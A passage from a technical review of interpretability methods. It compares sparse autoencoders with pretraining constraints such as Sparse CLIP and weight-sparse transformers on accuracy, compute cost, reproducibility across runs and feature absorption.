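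Very wide layers take a lot of compute to run, so Yang and colleagues used a mixture of experts, which runs only a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert and sends each token to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. To predict this without running every expert, it assumes the inputs to an expert's neurons follow a normal distribution and estimates how often they would be positive. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than SAE-based approaches. However, the routing rule favors experts with few active neurons, and the argument about cross-entropy suggests that this alone won't make each of those neurons monosemantic.

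### Sparse CLIP

CLIP learns to match images with captions rather than predict the next token. Qin and colleagues trained a large version on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs, with a ReLU on the output and 55,296 output dimensions, 72 times the usual number. That was the most that fit in their GPUs' 80 gigabytes of memory.

In earlier, smaller trials, Qin and colleagues also tried the two standard ways of making SAEs sparse, a penalty on total activation and TopK. Both sharply reduced the number of active dimensions at the start of training and led to lower accuracy than ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. They suggest that early sparsity limits what the network can learn. This problem doesn't apply to an SAE in the same way, because the network it is trained on has already finished learning.

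They trained two large sparse models, the second with a setting that made it sparser. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active output dimensions | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Classification accuracy, average of six datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

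The sparse models classified images as well as the ordinary one but were worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues think this may be because the sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, whereas captions often mention several things.

They compared their dimensions with SAE latents using a score called Clarity. For each dimension, they averaged the similarity, as judged by the original CLIP, between every pair of images that activated it. They then averaged over all dimensions that at least two images activated. On ImageNet, the dataset's baseline was 0.485. Two publicly available SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559. The sparser model thus covered about 14% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, compared with about 7% for the better SAE.

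The sparse models had the advantage, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the strategy. At least one of the SAEs was trained on a much smaller version of CLIP. Training an SAE of the same width on the ordinary model in the table would make the test fairer. Like semantic consistency, Clarity treats weak and strong activations alike.

Still, Sparse CLIP is good evidence that a non-negativity constraint can work far beyond 100 classes, provided the output is wide enough. But the constraint applies only to the final output, so neurons in earlier layers can be as polysemantic as in any other network. Sparse CLIP therefore makes the output easier to interpret, but not necessarily the computation that produces it.

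### Sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify the model's computation by forcing most of its weights to be zero. This limits how many connections each neuron has, rather than how many neurons are active.

Making weights sparse is a different goal from making activations monosemantic. A neuron with only two incoming connections can still be polysemantic if one comes from a cat detector and the other from a car detector, and a monosemantic neuron that responds only to Arabic script might need connections to hundreds of tokens. Barez and colleagues also treat feature-sparse and weight-sparse training as separate methods. Gao and colleagues nevertheless expected sparse weights to lead to cleaner features, because a model is less likely to spread a concept over many dimensions when each neuron can read from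 and write to only a few.

Their models are small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number of weights they keep falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also make the activations sparse, keeping only the largest quarter at each point in the network.

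To see whether this made the models simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do it. They added a switch to every neuron, every attention channel and every place where a layer reads or writes information. Switching a part off fixes its value at its average over the training data. They trained the switches to keep as few parts as possible while holding the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

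The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When Gao and colleagues instead switched off only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and important for these tasks.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies that value to the end of the string. A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible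 description, but they had chosen circuits that looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

If a model's total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. As with the chess models and Sparse CLIP, extra width reduces the tradeoff between performance and interpretability.

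However, Gao and colleagues estimate that their wide, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that GPUs are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software and training methods could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they rule out training a frontier model this way.

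They have also struggled to scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Their most optimistic goal is to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in larger models.

Sparse weights did not eliminate polysemantic neurons either. Some parts of the quotation-mark circuit had a single meaning across the training set, but others did not. In harder tasks, the models often spread a concept over several parts that also had other functions, though less than ordinary models do. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while large SAEs have millions. They also found that making the activations too sparse worsened the tradeoff between performance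 and circuit size. Sparse weights let the models keep more neurons active at once before those neurons became polysemantic.

### Explaining single weights

The circuits explain what parts of a model do in a few chosen tasks, but the same parts may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can describe, across all the training data, when a single weight matters.

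They set one weight in a feedforward layer to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to another language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule might pick out certain numbers, and another might pick out any word that follows a quotation mark.

To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it under the rule reverses 0.0008 of that increase, the recovery is 80%. They also restored the weight only where the rule did *not* apply, which should recover very little. The rule's score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second. If the second recovery is 20%, both values are 0.8, so the score is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more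 than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a rule that applied everywhere would pass, because it would recover the whole increase.

The share of non-zero weights with a passing rule, in per cent, was:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
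| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column counts only weights whose average score on ten further samples of text was reliably high. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the columns. The first model is one of Gao and colleagues' models. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. In that comparison, sparsity raised the robust share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The Python model's figure may be higher partly because code is so regular.

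Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights had no robust explanation. Results were better for the most important weights, about a quarter of which passed in the sparse models. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so these results are far from a full account of how the models work.

### The case for inhibiting monosemantic neurons

All of these projects are based on the assumption that more monosemanticity is desirable if the drawbacks are small enough. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind NCL, argue the opposite in *Learning Towards Emergence*. Earlier studies found that monosemantic neurons are harder to detect in larger models and matter less to their performance. Wang and colleagues suspect that this decline is one reason larger models do better, and that suppressing monosemantic neurons during pretraining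 would therefore improve a model.

They measure monosemanticity with a score that is easy to compute during training:

φ = (z − z̄)² ÷ S²

Here z is the neuron's value for one input, z̄ is its average value, and S² is its variance. The score is high when the neuron's value is unusual for that neuron. To check the score, Wang and colleagues took neurons that another method had identified as monosemantic, such as one for Python code. These neurons scored much higher on inputs with their own feature than on other inputs. Their scores on their own features were also higher than those of randomly chosen neurons on the features that suited those neurons best.

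They then measured 1,000 random neurons in each of six Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each neuron, they found the category with the highest average score, such as German text, and measured how far scores in that category differed from scores overall. The difference was smaller in larger models.

Their training method, L2E, penalises neurons with unusually high scores. To decide how many to penalise, Wang and colleagues track how often L2E penalises a neuron on an input from outside that neuron's best category, since this probably means it is suppressing a polysemantic neuron by mistake. They report that the method is effective in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

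The measurements may not mean that larger models are less monosemantic. The score detects rare activations, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated rare concepts scores highly on both. The comparison between models also depends on broad categories. Suppose a dataset has equal amounts of text in nine languages, and one neuron is active for all German text and no other text. Wang and colleagues' statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, would be 0.89 for this neuron. If a tenth of the German text is legal, the statistic would be 0.09 for a neuron active only for German legal text, although that neuron is just as monosemantic and more specific. Elhage and colleagues saw neurons become more specific in this way as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers where a larger model had separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters.

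Wang and colleagues acknowledge some of the problems. They cite a 2024 paper by Yan and colleagues on the limits of the earlier version of their method, which they had tested only in fine-tuning and on models of up to 88 million parameters. They also accept that the score had lacked experimental support.

Even if monosemanticity declines with scale, suppressing it wouldn't necessarily improve a model. The decline could be a side effect of larger models' greater capacity or their usually better predictions. SoLU's performance loss without normalisation suggests that forcing concepts onto single neurons can hurt a language model. But ordinary pretraining already lets a model use polysemantic neurons wherever they lower the loss, so it isn't obvious why discouraging monosemantic ones would help. Sparse CLIP's classification results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that monosemantic features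 limit performance, at least when the model has plenty of dimensions.

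## What does each strategy cost in accuracy and compute?

Making features monosemantic can reduce the network's accuracy on its own task. A classifier or search engine built on the new features may also do worse than one built on the old ones, and the training takes compute. The two strategies differ in all three respects, and a method that does well in one can do badly in another.

### The accuracy of the network itself

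An SAE used only for reading receives a copy of the network's activations, so it can't change the network's accuracy. A pretraining constraint changes the weights, so it affects everyone who uses the network, including people who never look at its features. Developers learn how much a constraint reduces accuracy only after paying for the training run, whereas they can discard a disappointing SAE without retraining the network.

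NCL seems to sacrifice little accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that it maintains or slightly improves performance. In most later tests it stayed within about a point of ordinary contrastive learning, although Zhang and colleagues found it nearly two points behind on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Other constraints reduce accuracy more. Sparse CLIP, for example, matched ordinary CLIP at classifying images but was up to 5.7 points worse at matching images with captions.

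The post-hoc strategy affects the network's accuracy if the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, because all the later layers then lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A researcher might make this replacement to find out how much of the network's behaviour the latents account for, or to make the network run only on features that people can inspect.

Gao and colleagues measured this loss in GPT-4, using their SAE with 16 million latents. When they replaced the activations five sixths of the way through the network with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

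An older measure makes the same SAE look more accurate than it is. It calculates how much of the performance lost by setting all the activations to zero is recovered by using the SAE's reconstruction instead, and the SAE scores 98.2%. But zeroing the activations ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. For example, if a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero, recovering 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. The model then gives the right token a probability about 16% lower on average, and a developer may need several times as much compute to make up for that increase in loss.

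Would a bigger SAE solve the problem? Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of SAEs trained with different amounts of compute:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

In the formula, C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average vector. With a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the formula gives an error of 0.24. Ten times as much compute lowers the error only to 0.21, and no amount would bring it below 0.09. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activations may be noise with no structure for an SAE to learn. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

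People who only want to steer a model can avoid most of this loss by multiplying the intended change in a latent by that latent's direction and adding the result to the original vector. This preserves the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Relying only on latents that we can explain reduces accuracy far more. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's value with a prediction from a simple explanation, a set of short text patterns. In the best case, the model did better than one that predicts each token from the previous token alone, but it lost most of the performance that the SAE's reconstruction had preserved. Richer explanations would presumably preserve more.

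If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, which allows a rough comparison with softmax linear units (SoLU). SoLU models without the extra normalisation performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, which would use 25 to 49% of the compute. With it, they performed like models at most about 5% smaller, which would use up to about 10% less compute. By this measure, changing the activation function in every feedforward layer did less damage than running GPT-4 on a reconstruction at a single point. However, the SoLU models still had many polysemantic neurons.

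### Classifiers built on latents

An SAE computes its latents from the network's activations, so the latents can't contain information the activations lack. A classifier with unlimited training data could therefore gain nothing from them. With limited data, it might still learn faster if a single latent already matched the concept it has to detect.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran each text through the language model Gemma-2-9B and took the activations at the last token. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression classifier (or probe) on them. For comparison, they trained five standard kinds of classifier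 directly on the activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, which is how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.

The experiment simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When the options included probes on latents, the practitioner would have chosen such a probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method sometimes does well on validation data by luck.

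The latents didn't help on average in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. They had also given the latents a small advantage by using test results to choose the SAEs and the number of latents.

The label-noise result conflicts with the gains that Zhang and colleagues found on photographs. The experiments differ in many ways, including the kind of data, the number of classes and the use of only a small selection of latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also tuned the penalty on large weights separately for each classifier, which Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing. This adds to the suspicion that part of the gain on photographs arose because the classifier on the ordinary features was poorly tuned.

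Probes on latents also often performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the texts were translated into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which latents did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary activations a comparable improvement, a classifier that learns which tokens to weight most. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so they depend on very few cases, but the drop shows how easily a weak baseline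 can make latents look useful.

The latents did have some practical value. One that responded to ungrammatical text helped reveal that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled. An ordinary classifier revealed the same problem, but latents make this kind of inspection easier because existing tools already describe them.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as a single data point, not a final judgment on SAEs, and note that even a perfect set of concepts might help a classifier only slightly. Their results also don't apply directly to NCL, because changing pretraining can change what information the network extracts. A classifier on NCL features could therefore in principle beat any classifier on ordinary features, but Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage on clean labels.

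### Sparse codes compared with retraining

Search engines often represent each document as a long vector and look for the vectors most similar to the query's. Shorter vectors make this faster. Matryoshka representation learning (MRL; Kusupati and colleagues, 2022) trains a network so that shortened vectors, such as the first 8, 16 or 32 numbers of each, also work on their own. This requires retraining the whole network. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the network frozen and trains a module like an SAE on its vectors. The paper doesn't measure monosemanticity, but its experiments compare sparse codes with retraining on accuracy and compute.

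A computer can search long sparse codes quickly because it can skip the zeros. A document with 32 active latents needs only 32 values and their positions, while the original vector might have 4,096 values. Wen and colleagues tested a plain TopK SAE and their own variant, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), which adds a contrastive loss to keep the codes of different inputs apart.

They applied both to NV-Embed-V2, a large text-embedding model. Averaged over the three datasets for each task, the scores were:

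| | Search time | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector, 4,096 numbers | 37.6 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| CSR, 32 active | 1.0 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Plain SAE, 32 active | 1.0 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Stella, an MRL model, 256 numbers | 2.6 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 |

The sparse codes lost little in clustering but much more in retrieval, where the plain SAE's score fell by more than 11 points. Wen and colleagues report a 61-fold speed-up over the original vectors at matched performance, but the search times they list imply a speed-up of about 38-fold, and performance is only roughly matched. On ImageNet, they report a 69-fold speed-up. Stella is a different model from NV-Embed-V2, so its scores don't isolate the effect of retraining.

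The image-caption matching tests are fairer because every method started from the same network. The table gives the percentage of MS COCO images for which a correct caption was among the top five results. The original 512-number vector scored 74.4%.

| Active dimensions | MRL | Plain SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| 128 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| 64 | 62.6 | 56.3 | 62.8 |

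CSR beat MRL in all 24 comparisons across two datasets, sometimes only barely. The plain SAE won most of the comparisons at 256 and 128 active dimensions but lost seven of eight at 64. Good short codes are therefore possible with a frozen network, but reconstruction alone is a poor training objective when very few latents can be active.

Training the sparse module on ImageNet took little compute, about half an hour on one GPU. The module had 1.1 million trainable parameters, compared with 86 million for MRL. That count may understate the training involved, however, because Wen and colleagues also list 86 million trainable parameters for the original vectors, which suggests that they had fine-tuned the network on the same data before freezing it.

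On ImageNet classification, modifying a frozen network beat training an MRL network from scratch only when fewer than 128 dimensions were active. With more dimensions, retraining was competitive. The gain in search speed doesn't depend on freezing the network, since a network pretrained to have sparse outputs could gain speed in the same way. Sparse CLIP, for example, has 55,296 output dimensions, but only about 365 are active for a typical input.

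### The compute for ResNet-18

Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate what each strategy cost in their comparison. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training photographs, and ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications to process one of them. The projector adds 42 million. A training step takes about three times as much work as simply running the network, because the program also has to calculate how to change the weights. Contrastive learning uses two copies of each photograph, and pretraining lasted 200 epochs, so the total is

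130,000 × 2 × 200 × 3 × 1.84 billion ≈ 290,000 trillion multiplications.

NCL needs this full run. Its ReLU adds no weights and only 2,048 comparisons per vector, so it costs practically nothing beyond ordinary pretraining.

The SAE has an encoder and a decoder with 2,048 × 2,048 weights each, or about 8.4 million in total. Running the frozen network once over every photograph takes about 240 trillion multiplications, and the resulting vectors fit in about one gigabyte. Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate training length for the SAE, but 200 epochs on the stored vectors would take

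130,000 × 200 × 3 × 8.4 million ≈ 650 trillion multiplications.

Together, these steps take about 0.3% of the compute for pretraining.

If the ordinary network already exists, switching to NCL takes over 300 times as much compute as adding an SAE. If nobody has trained the network yet, the NCL constraint adds no compute and the SAE adds 0.3%. That difference is too small to matter, so the choice should depend on accuracy and feature quality.

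Tuning an SAE takes less compute than tuning NCL, even for a new network. Zhang and colleagues tried five values for the number of active latents. Training five SAEs on the same stored vectors would take about 1.2% of the compute for one pretraining run, while trying five output widths or batch sizes for NCL would take five full pretraining runs.

### Large models and many layers

The gap between the two strategies stays wide for language models, but the compute and storage needed to train an SAE are no longer trivial. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that the volume of activations makes training resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Gemma-2-9B represents each token as 3,584 numbers in each of its 42 layers, so storing one layer's vectors for 40 billion tokens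 would take almost 290 terabytes at two bytes per number.

Wider SAEs also need more data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power of 0.65. Doubling the latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Since each token also needs about twice as much compute, total compute roughly triples.

An SAE covers only one place in the network, so researchers need another SAE for each layer they want to read. For Gemma-2-9B, an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 117 million weights. One for each layer would total 4.9 billion weights, more than half as many as the model has. With a million latents per layer, the total would be about 316 billion, or 34 times the size of the model.

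Even so, training all of these SAEs would take less compute than pretraining the model again. Gemma-2-9B was pretrained on 8 trillion tokens, 200 times the 40 billion used in the GPT-4 experiment. If each SAE were trained on 40 billion tokens, the narrow SAEs for every layer would take about 0.3% of the model's pretraining compute, and the wide ones about 17%. Collecting the vectors would add only about 0.2%, because one run of the model supplies them for every layer. Researchers can also use SAEs that other groups have already trained and released, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

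Running the SAEs takes additional compute each time the model is monitored. Reading one layer of Gemma-2-9B on every token with a 16,000-latent SAE would add about 0.6% to the model's compute. An SAE with a million latents would add about 40%, and using one that size on all 42 layers would take many times more compute than the model itself. Features built into the network during pretraining would not need this extra step.

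A constraint applied during pretraining could cover every layer in one run. An activation function such as SoLU adds little compute however many layers use it. However, NCL constrains only the final output, and weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. Developers who need readable features in many layers therefore have no pretraining method that reliably provides them with little extra compute, even though a suitable constraint could add almost none.

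## Are the features what the model computes with, and would a second run find them?

An SAE's description of an existing network can be wrong. Its latents might be the units the network computes with, or only one of many convenient ways to divide up the activations. A pretraining constraint avoids this problem for the features it applies to, because those are the network's own outputs. But it produces a different network, so it can't explain one that people already use.

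The advantage also depends on whether anything uses the constrained features. Sparse CLIP uses them to match images to captions, but developers usually discard NCL's constrained features along with the projector and keep the unconstrained backbone.

### Two SAEs on the same network

If a network had one definite set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should end up with the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training two SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights.

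Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions after scaling both to length one. They made one pairing using the encoder and another using the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is far above chance, because random directions in a large layer are almost at right angles, but it isn't very strict, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

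Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, so a researcher with only that SAE might never have learned about the country-name latent.

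Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. An average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They compared only decoder directions and used SAEs half as wide as those on Pythia, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The type of SAE made a large difference (all figures except the second column are in per cent):

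| SAE type | Active latents | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 60.2 | 3.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |

The oldest design was the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. At equal accuracy, JumpReLU was more stable than TopK, although it used more active latents. All of these SAEs were trained on the same layer, so the differences in stability come from the training method, not the network.

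### More data and better training

More training data makes latents more reproducible, but it may not make all of them stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at around 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The SAEs often reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference long before their latents matched, so an SAE can reconstruct well before it has settled on a particular set of latents.

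These figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same position in both SAEs (numbers 2,782 and 1,507). With many thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The comparison also includes only one 500-million-token SAE, so it doesn't show how closely two full-sized runs would agree.

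Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that an earlier method, the Archetypal SAE, appeared stable because every run started with the same clusters. Their own method instead constrains the SAE so that the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction equals one.

The reason is easiest to see with a single latent and no constants. Suppose the input is x = αd, where d is the decoder direction and α is a positive number. The encoder row e gives the latent a value of α(e·d), and the decoder returns α(e·d)d. This equals x only if e·d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't constrain e·d, and Brzozowski and Chung found that it was near zero for many latents. Fixing it at one almost eliminated dead latents and made SAEs from different seeds more similar on Gemma-2-2B. It usually improved reconstruction too, so greater stability doesn't always make reconstruction less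 accurate.

### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. They set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Because unstable latents are active less often, the researchers zeroed four of them for every stable one. Zeroing the stable latents still did much more damage.

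The unstable latents also tended to respond to more superficial patterns. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. But a latent with a small average effect can still matter for safety work, because a latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour would hardly change the average prediction.

They also argue that different runs find the same region of the activation space but divide it up differently. They illustrate this with artificial data containing 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts have directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run. They also found the shared plane, but latents for the 20 concepts in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is a local version of the rotation problem in contrastive learning.

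In GPT-2, the evidence for such shared regions is mixed. The unstable latents of one run span a region that also fits those of another run well, but its effective size is about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so it would contain about 60% of a random direction's squared length by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE. It worked about as well on another SAE, with an F1 score of around 0.7. So unstable latents have something in common across runs, even though the individual latents don't match.

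If this explanation is right, researchers could trust a group of latents as a description of a region without treating each one as a separate concept. They could also keep only the reproducible latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed about as well. The method requires training several SAEs first.

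### Networks and latents with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on copies with random weights. The copies have learned nothing, so SAEs trained on them can't reveal learned concepts. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE and used it to judge which tokens activated the latent.

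In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

One latent from an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A random network passes on much of the information about which word it received, and the SAE can pick that up. The latent is easy to explain, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the network learned.

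Heap and colleagues did find a difference between SAE latents in trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represented more abstract concepts. In random networks, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Trained and random networks also differ in how reproducible their latents are. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the explanations could still score highly.

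Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they gave each latent a random decoder direction and stopped training from moving it below a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had found the right directions, this restriction should have lowered its scores sharply. On Gemma-2-2B, the drop was small:

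| Test | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, the restriction still lets these SAEs learn a good deal about the network. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, which is far above chance in a layer with more than 2,000 dimensions. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should activate. The SAEs' scores therefore don't show that ordinary latents are arbitrary, only that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that the directions are right.

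The same arithmetic suggests one cause of seed dependence. Suppose two latents start at right angles to each other, and each moves as far as the restriction allows towards the same concept. Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the 0.7 needed to count as a match. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting points while the loss levels off. Some latents that look different across seeds may therefore have moved only partway towards the same concept.

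On artificial data with known features, good reconstruction didn't guarantee that an SAE found the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This is worrying for anyone using an SAE to find rare behaviours.

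### Feature absorption

A latent can also seem to track a feature but miss some cases of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is easy to check. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent activated on most words starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't activate on "short", even though the model could identify the word's first letter.

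A second latent, for the word "short", had *absorbed* the more general concept "starts with S". Its direction pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero made the model much less likely to name the right letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S component from its direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

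The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason it favoured a single latent for the cat in the earlier example. One latent pointing between the "starts with S" and "short" directions can rebuild the word with less total activation than two separate latents. The S latent then has to stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the first letter twice. A limit on the number of active latents creates the same incentive, since one latent replaces two.

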